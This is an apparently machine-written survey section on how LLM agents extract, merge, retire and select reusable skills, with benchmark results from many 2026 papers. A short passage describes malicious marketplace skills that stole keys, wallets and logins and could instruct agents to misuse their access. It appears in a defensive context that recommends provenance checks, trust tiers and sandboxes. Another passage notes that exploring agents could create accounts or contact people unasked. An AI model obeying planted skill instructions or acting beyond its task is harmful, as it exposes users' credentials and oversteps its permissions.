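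The untested text skills included over-specific ones like the September example. One was described as a skill for finding gaming accessories within a date range, although most of its steps would work for any product. Another combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, which is unhelpful to an agent that needs to put the product in a cart. ASI was also more selective, adding skills after 15.6% of attempts, compared with 31.4% for the text method.

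Callable programs had a clearer advantage on long tasks. Asked to change both the billing and shipping addresses after a move, the agent finished in 4 steps with ASI and 27 with text skills. Without skills, it reached the 50-step limit without finishing.

### SkillWeaver: practising before users arrive

*SkillWeaver* collects skills without needing user requests. GPT-4o looks at a website and proposes short tasks that would teach the agent something new, such as filling in a form, finding a particular page or collecting all the reviews of a product. The agent practises each task, and a model judges the attempt from the actions, the screenshots and any changes to the site. If the attempt succeeded, GPT-4o turns it into a Python function. The function's description includes a log of earlier uses and the page where the function has to start.

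A "honing" stage then tests the function by running it. If the function needs inputs, such as the colour and shape of a pill on a medical site, GPT-4o invents some. GPT-4o then uses any errors to debug the code. For example, when several buttons matched "Search" in the pill function's test, it rewrote the code to identify the right one. After a while, SkillWeaver also began to write functions that call several simpler ones.

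The agent explored each website for 160 rounds, attempting a new task or testing an existing function in each round. On WebArena, the functions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. GPT-4o's functions also raised the success rate of the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks from four live websites, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, but some of these sites had only eight or nine tasks.

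The agent often overlooked a suitable function or misused it. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, it didn't recognise that it could use its function for searching by cuisine. On another task, it chose the right recipe search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" and got no results. On the car site, the agent used functions to reach the right page in four of nine tasks, but its success rate stayed at 11.1% because it failed at the final steps.

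Practising in advance makes sense for a site that an agent will use often, because many tasks then benefit from the same 160 rounds. But an agent exploring a live site could create accounts or contact people without a user asking it to, a risk that ASI avoids. The researchers told the agent to avoid such actions, and during the live tests they checked every action before it ran.

### XSkill: separating procedures from tactical advice

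*XSKILL* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) extracts two kinds of knowledge from the same attempts. Its skills are documents with a workflow and reusable code for a type of task. Its "experiences" are short pieces of advice about a single decision, each with a condition and an action. In the dashboard example, the export procedure would be a skill, and "if the last evening is missing, check the time zone" would be an experience.

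XSkill works with agents that handle images as well as text. The agent attempts each training task several times. A model then reviews the attempts together with the images and the correct answer, so it can record, for instance, that the agent rotated a photo because it was upside down. It builds skills from the successful attempts and replaces specific names with placeholders. It writes experiences by comparing successful attempts with failed ones and looking for the decision that changed the outcome.

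Across four benchmarks, XSkill raised the average success rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 33.6% to 40.3% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 23.9% to 28.6%. GPT-5-mini gained 2.6 points and o4-mini gained 4.2 points when they used the knowledge that Gemini 3 Flash had collected.

An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of these benchmarks, VisualToolBench, supports keeping both kinds of knowledge. The success rate was 25.4% with neither, 26.6% with experiences alone, 27.5% with skills alone and 30.5% with both. Using both added 5.1 points, more than the sum of the two separate gains. Skills and experiences also had different effects. Tool calls failed less often with skills alone (15.3%) than with experiences alone (29.9%). Experiences led the agent to process images with code more often and search the web less.

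XSkill needs the correct answers to its training tasks, which a working agent rarely has. Jiang and colleagues call the method continual learning, but they tested only one round of collecting knowledge and then using it.

### Successes alone or failures too

Voyager, ASI, SkillWeaver and SkillX all build their skills from successful runs. This is a sensible default, but a successful run doesn't show which of its steps mattered. If the agent checks the last order's time in every stored run, the check might be essential or just a habit. A failed run without the check is evidence that it matters.

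*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini extract skills from collections of trajectories in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were successful. Collections of failures alone always gave the worst skills, but the best mixture depended on the benchmark. ALFWorld did best with mostly failures, while spreadsheet tasks and software repairs did better with mostly successes. Failures can show what to avoid, but they may not contain a working procedure.

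*SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each failed run with the most similar successful run. If the two runs had the same type of task, a model describes what the agent did in the successful run but not in the failed one. The model also groups all the failures by cause and all the successes by procedure. Another model then uses these summaries to write a single skill with a description of the task, steps that worked and mistakes to avoid.

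SkillGen then tests the skill on a separate set of $m$ tasks, with and without the skill in the prompt. It counts the repairs $n_{01}$, where the agent failed without the skill and succeeded with it, and the regressions $n_{10}$, where the opposite happened. The estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{m}.$$

If a skill repairs 9 of 50 tasks and breaks 4, its effect is $(9-4)/50$, or 10 percentage points. A model uses the lists of repaired and broken tasks to revise the skill, and SkillGen keeps the best version from all the rounds. If that version doesn't improve results enough, the agent runs without a skill.

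Keeping the best version matters because revision often makes a skill worse. By the eighth round, the agent scored on average 3.1 points lower with the latest version than without a skill, but 8.1 points higher with the best version so far. The second figure somewhat overstates the gain, since the highest of eight noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Results on fresh tasks avoid this problem. Ma and colleagues tested eight models on ten benchmark settings each, and the average gain per model ranged from 3.3 to 10.1 points. Of the 80 combinations, 50 improved, 25 stayed the same and 5 got worse. SkillGen also had a larger average gain than four other extraction methods, including SkillX, on ALFWorld and a simulated science lab. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of failures, because SkillGen also tests its skills more thoroughly. Removing only the lessons about failures lowered the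 gain on ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, which is more direct evidence that they help.

### Mining production traces

A company whose agents already handle thousands of requests has plenty of trajectories, often called traces, but it may not know which succeeded. Privacy rules can also prevent it from inspecting or grading them. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this missing information matters. It simulates the situation with benchmark runs, so its traces are probably tidier than real customer logs.

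GPT-5.4 extracted each skill from up to 50 traces, five from each of ten tasks. The prompt asked it to record which traces supported each lesson, how many different tasks they covered and whether any trace contradicted it. It had to keep one-off customer details out of the skill. Kang and colleagues compared three sets of evidence:

- successful runs of tasks that the agent nearly always completed
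- three successes and two failures from each of several tasks of medium difficulty, with labels showing which were which
- the same mixed runs without the labels

They also compared two kinds of skill. A workflow lists steps in order. An "ontology" describes the records, states and rules that the agent will encounter but leaves the order of steps open. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with no skills:

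| Benchmark and type of skill | Successes only | Mixed, labelled | Mixed, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business support, workflow | +2.4 | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| Business support, ontology | −0.5 | +2.9 | −0.4 |
| Professional work, workflow | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Professional work, ontology | +1.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 |

On the business-support tasks, such as handling refunds and account access, labels raised scores by an average of 3.1 points (95% interval 1.4 to 4.7). The labelled mixture of successes and failures also scored 2.4 points higher than successes alone, but the two sets came from tasks of different difficulty, so the failures may not explain the gain. On the professional tasks, such as financial analyses and legal memos, the type of evidence made no clear difference, and no gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

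Labels didn't help everywhere. In car insurance, workflows from unlabelled traces gained 7.0 points, while those from labelled traces gained only 3.7. Kang and colleagues examined individual runs and found that the skill from labelled traces had turned one US state's requirement into a general rule. In a consulting firm's helpdesk, by contrast, workflows from unlabelled traces lowered the success rate by 3.6 points. The unlabelled condition is also easier than real production, because the researchers used the hidden outcomes to choose traces with a useful mixture of successes and failures.

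## Adding, merging and deleting skills over time

An agent that keeps extracting skills soon has several for the same job. After a year, its library for a company's sales dashboard might hold four export skills. One dates from before the company renamed the Reports menu. Another applies New York time to every shop because the first shop was in New York. Each made sense when the agent stored it, but together they can be less useful than one good skill.

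An agent loads only a few skills per task, so near-copies can displace the one it needs. In *Skill++* (2026), similar, generic and duplicate skills accounted for 70.0% of the selection errors in a growing library.

Skills also become outdated without anyone editing them. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a checker that lists a skill's assumptions about outside services, packages and settings, then tests them. In cases with a known change, all its warnings were correct, but it found only 76% of the changes. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed.

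Rules that overreach are harder to spot, because nothing outside the library has changed. *SkillForge* (2026) classified discarded skills by fault. The most common was an overly rigid order of steps, which accounted for 67.8% to 77.7% of cases in ALFWorld, WebShop and search tasks. Repeated editing can make such faults worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for specific cells such as P6:Q6. Another edit fixed a real failure but weakened a bonus calculation that an earlier version had spelled out.

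*SkillFlow* (2026) found that once an agent had stored an incorrect skill, later tasks often inherited the same mistake. The strongest libraries in that benchmark had one or a few skills that the agent kept revising as new variants of a task came up. This favours merging skills, as AutoSkill does, over adding new ones.

### AutoSkill: learning one user's preferences

*AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that people don't have to repeat the same preferences to an assistant in every session. It turns those preferences into skills and revises the skills as the user says more. It does this without any training, using separate prompts that tell a language model to rewrite search queries, answer the user, extract skills, judge them and merge them.

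Suppose a shop owner asks for a summary of September's sales. The agent subtracts the refunds from the total and adds a paragraph of business advice. The owner replies, "In these monthly summaries, always list refunds on their own line." AutoSkill might then store this record:

```
name: monthly-sales-summary
description: Summarises a month of sales. Use when the owner
  asks how a month went.
prompt: |
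  # Goal
  Summarise one month's sales.
  # Constraints & Style
  - List refunds on their own line.
triggers: monthly sales summary, how was last month
tags: sales, reporting
examples: "Summarise September's sales."
version: 0.1.0
```

The business advice is missing because AutoSkill learns from the user's messages and not from the model's replies. Learning from the replies could add the model's own habits to the library as if the user had asked for them. The separation is less strict in practice than in the paper's equations, because the extraction prompt includes the model's earlier replies as context and relies on the model to follow an instruction not to treat them as evidence.

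In November, the owner opens a new session and asks for a summary of October's sales. AutoSkill rewrites the request as a search query $q$ and gives each skill $s$ a relevance score:

$$\text{Rel}(q, s) = \lambda\,\hat d(q, s) + (1-\lambda)\,\hat b(q, s)$$

Here $\hat d$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the query and the skill, and $\hat b$ is the BM25 keyword score, which gives more weight to rare words that the two texts share. AutoSkill scales both to between 0 and 1. The embedding score can match "how did October go?" with a skill about sales summaries, while the keyword score helps with exact names.

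Suppose $\lambda = 0.6$ and the sales skill has an embedding score of 0.85 and a keyword score of 0.40. Its combined score is $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.67$. A skill for polishing emails, with scores of 0.30 and 0.05, gets 0.20. If the threshold is 0.5, only the sales skill goes into the prompt, and the October summary lists refunds separately without a reminder.

The owner then adds, "Always round to whole dollars." The extractor proposes a new skill, and AutoSkill uses a similar hybrid score to find the closest existing one. The judge compares the two by the job, the type of output, the firm requirements, and the tools or workflow. It can add, merge or discard the candidate. Here it chooses to merge because both skills concern the same summary. The merge prompt instructs the model to combine the two texts without repetition, and the skill becomes version 0.1.1.

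In December, the owner asks for November's figures "in Spanish this time, since my partner is visiting". The agent retrieves version 0.1.1 of the skill, lists the refunds separately and rounds the amounts. The extractor should ignore the request for Spanish because it applies only once. If the extractor includes it anyway, the judge can still discard the candidate. If both fail, later summaries will also be in Spanish until someone notices.

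The merge prompt gives mixed guidance when the owner changes a preference, such as deciding that refunds should be subtracted after all. Its instructions are to import only additions that don't conflict with the existing skill, which would keep the old preference, but also to leave out stale constraints. The library also never shrinks, because the judge can discard a new candidate but none of its three choices removes a stored skill.

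Yang and colleagues ran the extraction on 22,511 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset, each with more than eight turns, and obtained 1,858 skills, or about one for every 12 conversations. They report the skills' topics, tags and version numbers. One skill, for rewriting English text in a professional tone, had gone through 34 revisions, while another, for psychological counselling, was still at its first version. These results don't measure task success. The version numbers are evidence that merging happens, but not that it improves the skills, and the bloated spreadsheet skill is a reason to doubt that it always does.

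### What the Library Drift experiments switched off

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is named for a problem in which an agent's accumulated skills make it do worse than it would with none. The paper tests Ratchet, a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 solves the tasks, diagnoses its failures and writes the skills. The tasks were 100 short Python problems that the model had failed at least once in five earlier attempts. Ratchet learned from 60 of them and was tested on the other 40.

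In each of 100 rounds, Ratchet grouped failures with a common pattern and could write a skill for any group of at least three. For a new task, a search produced a shortlist and the model picked one skill or none. Ratchet scored each skill as

$$\hat c = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{uses}}$$

and retired it if the score was $-0.10$ or lower after at least 100 uses. It kept at most 50 skills active, and a short style guide told the model how to write them.

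With everything switched on, the success rate rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% in the last ten rounds. The table compares the last ten rounds with the first ten, averaged over three runs:

| What changed | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (full system) | +32.8 |
| Skills written but never shown to the solver | +0.2 |
| Top search result always used, with no option to decline | +7.7 |
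| No style guide | +18.7 |
| Retirement after only 20 uses, at any score of 0 or below | −1.9 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | +37.4 |
| No check for failures that a skill already covers | +36.3 |
| Limit of 100 active skills instead of 50 | +31.7 |
| Style guide rewritten every ten rounds | +37.2 |

The ability to decline a skill and the style guide both mattered a great deal. The two explicit duplicate checks didn't help, perhaps because the style guide already kept the skills distinct, though a larger library might need them. Doubling the limit barely changed the average gain but made the runs less consistent, with gains ranging from 17.2 to 44.0 points.

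These results don't show that a library decays if it only grows, because every run kept a size limit and some retirement. The only run that ended below its starting point had too few skills, because harsh retirement left only two active.

Zhang and colleagues attribute that collapse to small samples, since a decent skill can look bad by chance over 20 uses. The scoring formula probably contributed too, because it measures how often the agent succeeds with a skill without subtracting how often it would have succeeded anyway. A skill that raises success on hard tasks from 25% to 40% scores $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$, so even the full system would eventually retire it. Under the harsh rule, a skill has to succeed in more than half of its uses to be kept, on tasks that the model alone solves less than a third of the time.

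The same mismatch undermines the paper's proof that performance can't fall far below the level without skills, because the proof depends on the score being an estimate of a skill's added benefit. Even if it were, the guarantee would allow a fall of 35 points with the default settings, so it would not protect a model that starts at 26%.

*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 150 real software repairs with a coding agent. Success on the test tasks rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. Luck inflates such a peak, as it does SkillGen's best scores. On the Python problems, even the runs without skills peaked nine points above their start.

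### SkillCommit: replaying old cases before widening a skill

Merging two skills usually produces one that applies to more tasks. For example, "set the time zone on the sales dashboard" might become "set the time zone on every dashboard", which would break a dashboard that adjusts its time zone automatically. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) allows such a change only after the wider skill has solved every case that the narrower ones were known to fix.

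SkillCommit starts with a failed task. A teacher model, which has the correct answer, compares the failed attempt with a correct one and writes a short "patch" that must not contain the answer. The agent then retries the task with up to three versions of the patch, and 88.0% of failures end with a patch that works.

Next, SkillCommit looks for existing skills with similar wording and tests whether they are interchangeable with the patch. It tries the old skill on the new task and the patch on the old skill's tasks, then calculates the share of these attempts that succeed. For example, an old skill might cover three tasks. If it solves the new task and the patch solves two of the three old ones, the score is $(1+2)/4 = 0.75$. A model also checks that both work for the same reason. If they pass, SkillCommit writes a broader skill and replays it on all four tasks. It accepts the skill if all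 four succeed. If only some do, it can narrow the skill to those tasks and test it again. Otherwise the old skill and the patch stay unchanged.

He and Yang tested SkillCommit on airline rules, basketball contract rules, two kinds of legal question, logic puzzles and ciphers. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score rose from 68.2% without skills to 87.8%, while the best competing method reached 73.7%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 47.3% to 77.3%. Part of the advantage came from keeping correct answers correct. On the airline tasks, SkillCommit and the older method ExpeL each corrected 24 errors, but only ExpeL also got questions wrong that had been answered correctly before, eight in total.

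All of this depends on having correct answers, and replay can only protect saved cases. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

### SELM: scoring skills and retiring the weak ones

Replaying every old case takes more computation as a skill's record grows. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps two running scores for each skill. *Utility* tracks the rewards on tasks where the agent retrieved the skill. After each batch, it moves 40% of the way to the latest average, so a skill with a utility of 0.50 and a latest average of 0.20 drops to $0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.38$. *Confidence* goes up or down by one when a model reviews the trajectories and votes for or against the skill.

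Utility also affects which skills the agent retrieves, with a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for relevance to the task. If a skill's utility falls below a threshold or its confidence falls below zero, SELM moves it to a "graveyard" and blocks its name from returning, though the same bad advice could still come back under a new name. Like Ratchet's score, utility can make a useful skill for hard tasks look worse than a useless one for easy tasks.

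SELM keeps a set of changes only if the whole revised library scores better than before on separate tasks. Without a coding-agent framework, Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 50.7% of SkillsBench tasks with SELM, compared with 31.5% without skills and 48.2% with the best competing method. Its score on SpreadsheetBench rose from 44.3% to 56.8%. SELM didn't always score highest. Inside Claude Code, for example, the competing method EvoSkill scored 75.4% on questions about financial documents, while SELM scored 73.1%.

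One small run shows that adding skills isn't always enough to raise an agent's score. Qwen3-30B-A3B began with five skills and scored 17.5% on the validation tasks. Adding five more left the score unchanged. The score rose to 30.0% in the next round, when SELM added two skills and voted down four.

### WikiSkill: undoing the skill but keeping the lesson

A rejected update is evidence of what doesn't work, and a system that deletes it may propose it again. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps skills separate from a "wiki" of notes about recurring failures, successful strategies and past proposals. If a new or edited skill doesn't improve the score on validation tasks, WikiSkill restores the previous skills but never rolls back the wiki, which also records the rejected edit and its score.

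In one ALFWorld run, the agent kept picking up an object, examining it and putting it back. WikiSkill first proposed a general skill about acting towards a goal, but rejected it because it didn't help. It then used the record of that rejection to propose a concrete rule, never to return an item to the place it came from. It accepted this rule, and a later revision added another against repeating the same operation on an item. In a typical run, WikiSkill made eight proposals and accepted two or three.

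Across five benchmarks, the average score rose from 26.2% to 38.5% for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, from 39.4% to 63.3% for Qwen-3.6-27B, and from 49.5% to 68.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. WikiSkill had the highest average for all five models tested. However, the software put the full text of every active skill into the agent's prompt, so the experiments did not test finding the right skill in a large library.

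The experiments also showed that a skill can go stale when the operator changes the model. Spreadsheet skills that Qwen-3.5-4B had developed for itself cut Gemini's success rate from 50.5% to 18.1%. They contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses that stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts, and extra checks that used up its allowed steps.

These systems used different models and tasks, so their headline scores don't show which safeguard is best. Tests that remove one part of a system are more informative:

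| System and test | No skills | Full system | Part removed | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillCommit, basketball rules | 28.9% | 71.1% | Replay of the merged skill | 48.9% |
| SELM, SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 56.5% | Validation of the new library | 42.5% |
| SELM, SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 56.5% | Graveyard | 50.4% |
| WikiSkill, average of four benchmarks | 40.4% | 63.7% | Wiki | 48.7% |

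SELM without validation did slightly worse than using no skills, which is stronger evidence that unchecked updates can do harm than anything in the Library Drift experiments. WikiSkill's test covers only the wiki, so it doesn't measure how much the rollback contributes. Letting the agent itself read the wiki during training tasks lowered the final average to 60.9%, possibly because the agent then used the notes to solve tasks and exposed fewer gaps in the skills.

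### SkillBoost: skills that fit their practice tasks too closely

The average score can hide new failures. If an edit to a skill fixes 20 tasks and breaks 18, the average goes up, but tasks that some users relied on no longer work. Edits can also fit the practice tasks so closely that they don't help with new ones. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this skill overfitting in *SkillBoost*.

One evaluation compared scores on practice tasks with scores on new tasks for five models on four benchmarks. SkillOpt, which repeatedly edits one skill document, scored an average of 7.8 points lower on new tasks. The largest drop was 26.7 points, for Qwen-3.6-plus on mathematics. Trace2Skill, which combines lessons from many trajectories, had an average drop of 9.5 points.

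SkillBoost's average gap was only 0.1 points. It traces each group of failures to a part of the skill, such as the workflow or the constraints, and writes four alternative repairs for that part. It accepts the best repair only if that repair fixes more tasks than it breaks and breaks fewer than a set limit. SkillBoost rejected one edit that expanded a rule from 87 lines to 150 because the edit fixed 20 spreadsheet tasks but broke 23 others.

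SkillBoost also did well on new tasks, so the small gap can't be explained by the skill having taught the model nothing. With SkillBoost, Claude Opus 4.6's score on SpreadsheetBench rose from 50.0% to 82.5%, compared with 70.4% with SkillOpt. The score fell to 75.7% when SkillBoost chose repairs by the failures they fixed, without checking the full set of tasks.

Narrow edits and short skills seem a more likely explanation for the lack of overfitting than the acceptance test. The test runs on the same tasks that supplied the failures, so it can catch a repair that breaks one of them but not a repair that works only on them. SkillOpt's documents grew with every revision on all four benchmarks, while SkillBoost's stayed compact and in one case got shorter.

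### Skills from outside the library

Performance tests won't catch a malicious skill that also does its job. A downloaded skill could export the right sales report every time while sending the user's passwords to a stranger. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major agent marketplace. The skills stole API keys (the codes that give programs access to online services), cryptocurrency wallets and login details from browsers.

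A skill's scripts can run harmful code, and its text can include instructions to misuse the agent's existing access. Maintainers of a library that accepts outside skills therefore need to check where each skill came from and who is responsible for it. Jiang and colleagues also recommend trust tiers, which give a skill from an unknown publisher fewer permissions than one the organisation has reviewed, and sandboxes, which isolate running code from the rest of the computer.

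A skill should have only the permissions its task requires. A skill that exports a sales report needs access to the dashboard and a folder for the file, but not to saved passwords or unrelated servers. Updates need the same checks as new skills, since a publisher can add harmful code to a skill that was safe when the library first accepted it.

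## Choosing a skill from a large library

A skill helps only if the agent finds it. In staged loading, the agent chooses from the names and descriptions of all the skills in the library. Alternatively, a separate search program called a retriever first selects a few candidates for the agent to choose from. *The Router Within* (2026) notes that reading every description takes up space in the agent's context, but that a retriever usually interprets the task less well than the agent does.

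Loading every skill in full avoids the choice but works badly. In *SkillSeek* (2026), loading all 192 skills gave the agent the same pass rate as loading none and increased token use by 59%. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested a library of 1,000 skills on ALFWorld, where the agent scored 47.9 with the skills' full text and 72.1 with compressed descriptions.

### Li's selection experiments

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested how well a model chooses a skill when it reads every skill's description. Li wanted to replace a team of agents with one agent that has a skill for each role, which works only if the agent can pick the right skill.

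Li created 200 artificial skills in fields such as mathematics, coding and translation. A typical entry was "Calculate Sum: Calculate the sum of the given numbers". Each test gave GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o a library of 5 to 200 of these skills and requests that each matched one skill. The model had to name the right skill but not carry out the task.

Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

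$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + (N/k)^g}$$

Here $N$ is the number of skills, $a$ is the accuracy in small libraries, $k$ is the library size at which accuracy has fallen to half of $a$, and $g$ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, $a$ is about 0.97, $k$ is 91.8 and $g$ is 1.72, which gives:

- 20 skills: $0.97 / (1 + 0.073) \approx 0.90$
- 100 skills: $0.97 / (1 + 1.16) \approx 0.45$
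- 200 skills: $0.97 / (1 + 3.82) \approx 0.20$

For GPT-4o, $k$ is 83.5 and $g$ is 1.56, so the stronger model reached the halfway point slightly sooner. Li suggests this may just be noise in the fit.

### A phase transition or a gradual decline?

The fitted curve declines gradually, although Li calls this pattern a phase transition, meaning that accuracy stays stable up to a critical library size and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o-mini, each added skill lowers accuracy by about 0.53 percentage points at 20 skills, 0.65 points at 42 skills (the steepest part of the curve) and 0.41 points at 100. Accuracy falls to 90% of its maximum at 26 skills and to 10% of its maximum at 329. $k$ is not a safe limit, since more than half the choices are already wrong at that size.

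The constants also depend on the library. For GPT-4o and 120 skills, the formula gives 35%, but Li measured about 63% in a later experiment with a different set of 120. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini found the right tool among 100 in 88.2% of cases, about twice what Li's formula gives for 100 skills.

### Similar descriptions

One reason for these differences is that some libraries contain more skills that resemble each other. In another experiment, Li started with 5 to 20 clearly different skills and added up to two similar competitors for each, such as "Compute the mean of all values" for "Add all numbers together". With no competitors, both models chose correctly every time, even among 20 skills. One competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 points, and two lowered it by 17 to 63 points. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini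 37%, so the stronger model was more accurate here.

Similar skills lower selection accuracy even when the library doesn't grow. In libraries of 20 skills, accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower when the skills formed ten similar pairs than when all 20 were different.

Similarity probably explains much of the main curve as well. The 200 skills came from 40 categories of five, so larger random samples contained more similar skills. On average, a skill had 0.4 others from its category in a library of 20, 2 in a library of 100 and 4 in the full set. A library of clearly different skills could probably grow much larger before accuracy fell as far. Li therefore recommends merging near-duplicates and writing specific descriptions.

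The length of the instructions made no clear difference to accuracy. Li put versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens into the selection prompt, and the accuracy curves largely overlapped. But the instructions came from templates, with lines such as "Execute the calculation and return the result", so they contained little that could help or mislead the model.

For large libraries, Li tried hierarchical routing, in which the model picks a group of skills and then one skill within it. With 60 to 120 skills in groups of three, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. AgentSkillOS also organises skills by capability. Real collections rarely divide as neatly as Li's groups, though, and a model that picks the wrong group can't then choose the right skill. Li's scoring also accepted only one skill as correct, even when the same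 group contained a similar one, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", so some of the errors would have been harmless in practice.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 can handle more options than earlier models, but their accuracy still falls as the number grows. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a multiple-choice test that didn't involve skills. The model scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

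*SkillCoach* (2026) tested selection from libraries of up to 50,000 real skills, using F1, a score that penalises both missed skills and wrong picks. The first lasting drop of at least 0.10 came at about 45 irrelevant skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55 for GPT-5.5. Other models collapsed much later, DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 6,400 and Kimi K2.6 at about 20,000. These collapses look more like a phase transition than Li's results do. However, 6,400 descriptions at 60 tokens each take 384,000 tokens, so the cause may be the length of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the choice.

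Li's prompt required the model to name a skill, but a working agent can also open none. In *Skill-Use* (2026), opening no skill became the main failure as libraries grew from 1 to 30 skills. Most of the decline came between 1 and 10 skills, and little changed after that.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same problem when it added only irrelevant skills to the library and kept the tasks and the right skills fixed. Agents opened fewer skills or none at all. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full library, without solving the task, they still selected 73.9% of the right ones. This suggests they could often recognise a useful skill but failed to look for it while working. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. This decline was smaller than the decline in skill use because strong agents sometimes solve a task without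 the skill.

### Skill shadowing

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured how much a larger skill library lowers an agent's pass rate. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SkillsBench, using only the 38 combinations of task and model in which each skill written for the task raised the pass rate by at least 4 points on its own. Compared with agents that had only those helpful skills, agents with 52, 102 and 202 skills in total had pass rates 8, 14 and 21 points lower, respectively.

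They divide this loss into two effects. In skill shadowing, the other skills keep the agent from using the helpful ones. For example, when asked to count coins in a Mario game, the agent repeatedly picked "video-frame-extraction", a skill from other tasks, over the three skills written for the job. In context overhead, the agent picks the right skills but performs worse because the prompt is longer.

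To separate these effects, Song and Wei sorted the attempts by which skills the agent opened:

| Skills opened | Share, helpful skills only | Pass rate | Share, 202 skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful ones | 88.0% | 52% | 52.6% | 45% |
| At least one other | 0% | – | 8.9% | 9% |
| None | 12.0% | 12% | 38.5% | 7% |

With only the helpful skills, the overall pass rate is $0.880 \times 0.52 + 0.120 \times 0.12 \approx 47\%$. The same calculation for 202 skills gives 27%. If the agent had kept choosing as well as before, but with the lower pass rates of the large library, the result would be $0.880 \times 0.45 + 0.120 \times 0.07 \approx 40\%$. Context overhead therefore accounts for the 7-point drop from 47% to 40%, and shadowing for the 13-point drop from 40% to 27%. Song and Wei estimate 7 and 14 points.

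In cases of shadowing, the agent more often picked no skill than a wrong one, although the term suggests the latter. Haiku opened no skill in 65.9% of attempts with the largest library, up from 19.1% with only the helpful skills. Sonnet nearly always opened a skill, but in 14.0% of attempts it opened at least one that wasn't among the helpful ones.

Song and Wei conclude that poor selection (shadowing) is the main problem and the longer prompt (context overhead) a minor one. The data support the first claim better than the second. The 95% interval for shadowing is 6 to 26 points, while the interval for overhead is −13 to 25, so the effect of overhead could be zero or as large as that of shadowing. For Sonnet alone, the estimate for overhead (11 points) is higher than for shadowing (4 points). *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) adds that the 21-point drop isn't an estimate of the typical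 effect, because the study included only cases in which the skills were known to help.

### SkillRouter: searching the full text

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, tested which text a retriever should search in a very large collection. They used about 80,000 skills and 75 requests from SkillsBench, and measured how often the top result was one of the right skills. The sizes in the table are in billions of weights (B):

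| Search system | Names and descriptions | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model (0.6B) | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Embedding model (8B) | 25.3% | 64.0% |
| Embedding model (8B) and reranker (8B) | 24.0% | 68.0% |

The median description had 21 words, compared with 704 for the instructions. Two skills might both be described as exporting sales reports, and only the instructions would show which company's dashboard each was for. The lack of such details in template text also helps explain why adding the instructions made no difference in Li's experiment.

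Better descriptions close part of the gap with full-text search. When GPT-5.4-mini rewrote the correct skills' descriptions from their full text, the top result was correct in 53% to 61% of cases, up from 24% to 27%. Searching the full text was still 7 to 21 points better. This comparison favours the rewritten descriptions, because the competing skills kept their old ones.

SkillRouter searches in two steps. An embedding model first finds the 20 skills whose precomputed vectors are closest to the request's. A reranker then processes the request together with each of these skills and ranks the skills by relevance. Reranking is more accurate than comparing vectors but would be far too slow for 80,000 skills.

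Zheng and colleagues trained the embedding model on 37,979 pairs of a skill and an artificial request. Each request also came with ten wrong skills, most of them similar to the right one in meaning, wording or category. Public collections contain many skills that do the same job under different names, so about 10% of these supposedly wrong skills were probably right. Removing them raised accuracy by 4 points. The reranker had to learn to compare the 20 candidates with each other. A version trained to judge each candidate separately scored only 43.3%, compared with 74.0% for the final system.

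That 74.0% is 6 points higher than the score of the best untrained system, which is 13 times larger and takes 5.8 times as long. But the test had 75 requests, so the gap is only four or five requests. On a second set of 256 requests, the two systems scored nearly the same, at 64.1% and 63.7%. The conclusion that a small trained retriever can match a much larger one is therefore better supported than the conclusion that it can beat one.

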